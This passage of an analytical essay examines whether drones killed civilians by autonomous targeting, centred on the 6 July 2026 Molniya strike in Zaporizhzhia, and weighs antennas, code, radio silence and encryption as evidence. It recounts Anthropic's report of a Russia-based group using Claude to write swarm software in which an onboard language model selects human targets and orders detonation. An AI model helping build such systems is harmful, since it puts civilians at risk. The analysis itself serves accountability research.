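Finding an AI chip is much weaker evidence, as it would be in an inspection before use. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, every mass-produced version of Russia's cheap Molniya attack drone has basic AI that keeps it locked on the pilot's chosen target after the control link fails. Kallenborn considers the absence of an AI chip strong evidence against autonomy. That seems reasonable for a drone that has to recognise vehicles on camera, but not for a weapon such as the Harpy, which homes in on radar signals.

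Reaction speed has to be measured accurately to be useful as evidence. Suppose a truck comes out from behind a barn and the Plover, the invented munition from earlier sections, turns towards it 0.4 seconds later. With a one-second radio delay each way, an operator's command would take at least two seconds to reach the Plover, so no operator ordered that turn in response to the truck appearing. But the operator might have locked on to the truck before it went behind the barn. If the link had almost no delay, only a reaction within about a quarter of a second would rule out a pilot, and a shaky phone video might not be clear enough to measure that.

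The number of drones in an attack is more useful when investigators also know how many pilots there were. If 60 Plovers arrive evenly over two minutes and each needs a pilot for its last 90 seconds, about 45 need one at the busiest moment. A unit with 12 pilots could not have steered them all. Pre-programmed coordinates would explain hits on buildings just as well as autonomous targeting would, but they would not explain hits on trucks that arrived after the launch. Kallenborn therefore suggests watching for drones that adapt to events.

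Two of CSIS's examples show how hard it is to tell from a drone's behaviour whether a human was controlling it. In May 2025, seven Russian V2U drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS sees this as evidence that the drones selected targets autonomously and decided as a group. But it also reports that V2Us intercepted that June and July contained mobile network modems, and that only those recovered in October and November had none. An operator might therefore have redirected the May group through that network. In the other example, Ukrainian specialists studied footage of a strike by a Lancet drone, whose maker advertises its AI, and thought the final manoeuvres looked like a human pilot's.

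### The strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One exploded nearby and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises in detail. Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators told the newspaper that the drones were Molniyas with these features:

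- They carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.
- They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars.
- The unencrypted memory held images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course.
- The code showed what kinds of target the developers had trained the software to recognise and attack.

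The Ukrainians inferred from these findings that a crew had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and that its software was supposed to find a specific object to hit as it approached, such as a propane tank. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall, and exploded near people sheltering below.

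The argument that no person chose the final target has four steps:

1. Without an antenna or radio traffic, nobody could steer the drone or see through its camera after launch.
2. The camera, computer and stored images allowed it to reach the area without a pilot.
3. The code told it to look for certain kinds of object.
4. A person therefore chose the petrol station, but software was left to choose what to hit there.

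The next table compares this explanation with two others in which a person did choose the target.

| Finding | A pilot locked on to the target | A crew programmed an exact aim point | Software was to pick the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No antenna | Contradicts it | Fits | Fits |
| No radio signals | Fits only if the link had already failed | Fits | Fits |
| Nvidia computer | Fits | Fits | Fits |
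| Terrain images | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Code for types of target | Not needed | Not needed | Expected |

The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody was piloting the drone remotely, but investigators would need the code to tell whether it searched for a target or flew to a fixed point. The Insider reports that Ukraine's military intelligence also found a Jetson Orin computer in a new Russian cruise missile, so finding one does not by itself show what it was for.

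### How well the inference holds up

The evidence that the drones had no radio link is fairly good. Forensic investigators looked for antennas and air defence officials monitored radio signals, so a mistake by one group would not explain the other's finding. Radio monitoring alone could miss a drone that receives commands without transmitting, while its pilot watches the target through another drone's camera. A missing antenna rules that out, unless the explosion destroyed the antenna or the investigators overlooked a thin wire inside the airframe. They would be less likely to overlook a wire in the Molniyas that came down largely intact.

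The code is more important, but outsiders have had less opportunity to check it. Code that recognises objects does not by itself show that a drone would attack them. Developers often start with software trained on COCO, a public collection of images labelled with 80 kinds of object, including people, trucks and pizza. A drone running that software unchanged could recognise objects its makers never meant it to attack. To support the Ukrainian account, the code must also contain instructions to choose a recognised object and steer towards it. The investigators said they had found what the drone would attack, but the published accounts do not quote the code.

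Another weakness is that the reporters did not examine the drone that killed the three people. Ukrainian officials showed them the wreckage of two other Molniyas, and they photographed the Nvidia module in each. The officials say they examined the fatal drone too. Tom's Hardware is less specific. It mentions modules "recovered from this attack", which could include modules from other drones in the group, and modules from intact test drones. Drones launched together probably had the same equipment, but a crew testing new software might well have put different versions on different drones.

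The evidence supports the conclusion that nobody could call off the attack and that software was due to make the final choice of target. But even if everything the investigators reported is right, it does not show that the fatal drone had selected a target. The drone hit the wall before reaching the petrol station, perhaps before its software had recognised anything, and the software almost certainly did not choose to hit the wall or the three people beneath it. A log of what the software detected and when could settle whether it had selected a target, but the published accounts do not mention one.

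People also made the decision that put civilians in danger when they selected a petrol station in a city and, apparently, software that would look for fuel tanks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This is a case of approval before launch, where nobody can look at the target again. A pilot with live video might have steered round the building or noticed the people, though we can't know whether that pilot would have turned away.

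All the investigators were on Ukraine's side. Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as reckless and in persuading other countries to keep Western electronics out of them. But its experts described these drones before the deaths. Internetua's *Це поганий знак* (2026), published on 1 July, reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advised Ukraine's defence minister, had found a Molniya with a camera and a computer but no control antenna. He said Ukraine had earlier found the same arrangement in the V2U. Two days later, Zakharchenko's *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) reported that Russia was using large numbers of autonomous Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) describes Ukrainian forces intercepting AI-equipped Molniyas in late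 June. These reports make it unlikely that Ukraine invented the story to explain the deaths, although they too come from Ukrainian sources.

Nvidia provided the only outside confirmation, and it covers only the hardware. After seeing the newspaper's photographs, the company identified the modules as Jetson Orins. It said it did not sell them in Russia, but that resellers made them widely available. Organisations such as Conflict Armament Research specialise in tracing parts like these. Tracing can reveal who supplied a drone, but not who chose its target.

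The claim that this attack was the first of its kind is less secure, and "first documented" is a safer description. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. But an earlier CSIS paper says that Russia kept developing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Those casualties may have been injuries, or the evidence about whether a human chose the targets may have been weaker.

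### Russia's silence and a team of Russian freelancers

Russia does not appear to have answered the accusation officially. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* said in August that Russian authorities had not publicly acknowledged the incident. Before the strike, Life.ru's *Без связи и контроля извне* (2026) had presented Beskrestnov's discovery as a success for the Russian defence industry. Life.ru receives funding from a Russian ministry, so its tone suggests that officials were not keen to hide the technology. In September, Lenta.ru's *На Украине рассказали об умных ударах российских «Молний» с ИИ* (2026) relayed Beskrestnov's claim that Molniyas use AI to find and hit targets by themselves.

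Both articles repeat a Ukrainian claim, so they do not confirm it independently, and neither is a government statement or a confession to the strike. Still, the Russian outlets seem to have regarded autonomy as something to boast about, whereas Turkey and STM quickly denied that the Kargu-2 had attacked autonomously in Libya.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), by the American AI company Anthropic, describes a Russia-based group that used the company's Claude models to write software for a swarm of small attack drones. The group began in mid-May 2026 and called the project "DronDoc" or "Serafim". It trained a vision system on Ukrainian combat footage to sort targets into "enemy" and "friendly". A small language model on the drone could select targets, including a class called "person", and order detonation without a human in the loop. The developers tested the code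 in simulation and loaded low-level software on to real circuit boards, but Anthropic reports no combat use.

Anthropic thinks the developers were a small team of freelancers, not part of the Russian state. They claimed to have money from several state bodies, including the Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic could not verify this. Its account of the group does not mention Zaporizhzhia and describes small first-person-view drones, not the fixed-wing Molniya, so it does not show who wrote the Molniya's software. It makes the Ukrainian account of that software a little more plausible, because it shows that Russian developers were working on target selection without a person at about the same time.

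An AI supplier can offer evidence that wreckage doesn't contain, because it can see what developers asked its models for while building the weapon. Anthropic has an interest in showing that it catches misuse, but it also had to admit that its models had helped with this work. It banned the accounts and did not publish the full code, so outsiders must largely trust its description. Developers can avoid leaving such evidence with a company by running an open-weight model on their own computers. CSIS says Russia already builds many of its AI tools on such models.

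### What was missing in Libya

The evidence on Zaporizhzhia is much better than that on Libya in 2020, where the UN panel published no findings from a Kargu-2's receiver, code or radio traffic. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could name the date, place and victims, and explain which physical findings led to their conclusion.

Wreckage would also have been harder to interpret in Libya. The antenna-less Molniya has no mode in which a pilot can take over, but the Kargu-2 normally communicates with an operator, so an intact one would have a receiver whichever mode its crew had used. A force that wanted to keep outsiders uncertain could therefore leave the receiver in place and fly the drone autonomously.

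### What encryption and self-destruction would hide

Encryption would hide the most important evidence, the list of targets. If the memory of the Molniyas had been encrypted, investigators could still have found the camera and the computer, noticed the missing antenna, recorded the radio silence and concluded that nobody was able to stop the attack. But without the list, all of these findings would also have fitted a drone flying to an exact point that a person had programmed.

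Armies have a good military reason to encrypt drone software, so encryption is not a sign that they are hiding an unlawful attack. An enemy who can read the software can learn which shapes it detects and build better decoys. Russian developers now know that Ukraine has read theirs. But a drone without a radio must carry whatever it needs to unlock its own software, so a well-equipped laboratory may still be able to extract this and read the software.

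If the drone destroyed itself, the physical evidence would be lost as well. An investigator with only burnt foam and circuit board fragments could not tell whether it had ever had an antenna. Recordings of its flight and radio silence would survive, but neither would show whether software or a person had picked the target.

In a large war, however, self-destruct devices would have to be extremely reliable to hide everything. If 200 drones came down without exploding and the device worked 95% of the time, about ten would be left for investigators to examine. Most would probably land in territory held by the side under attack, so the attacker's enemy would again be the first to open them. If their software were encrypted, even intact wrecks might not reveal who or what was meant to choose the target.
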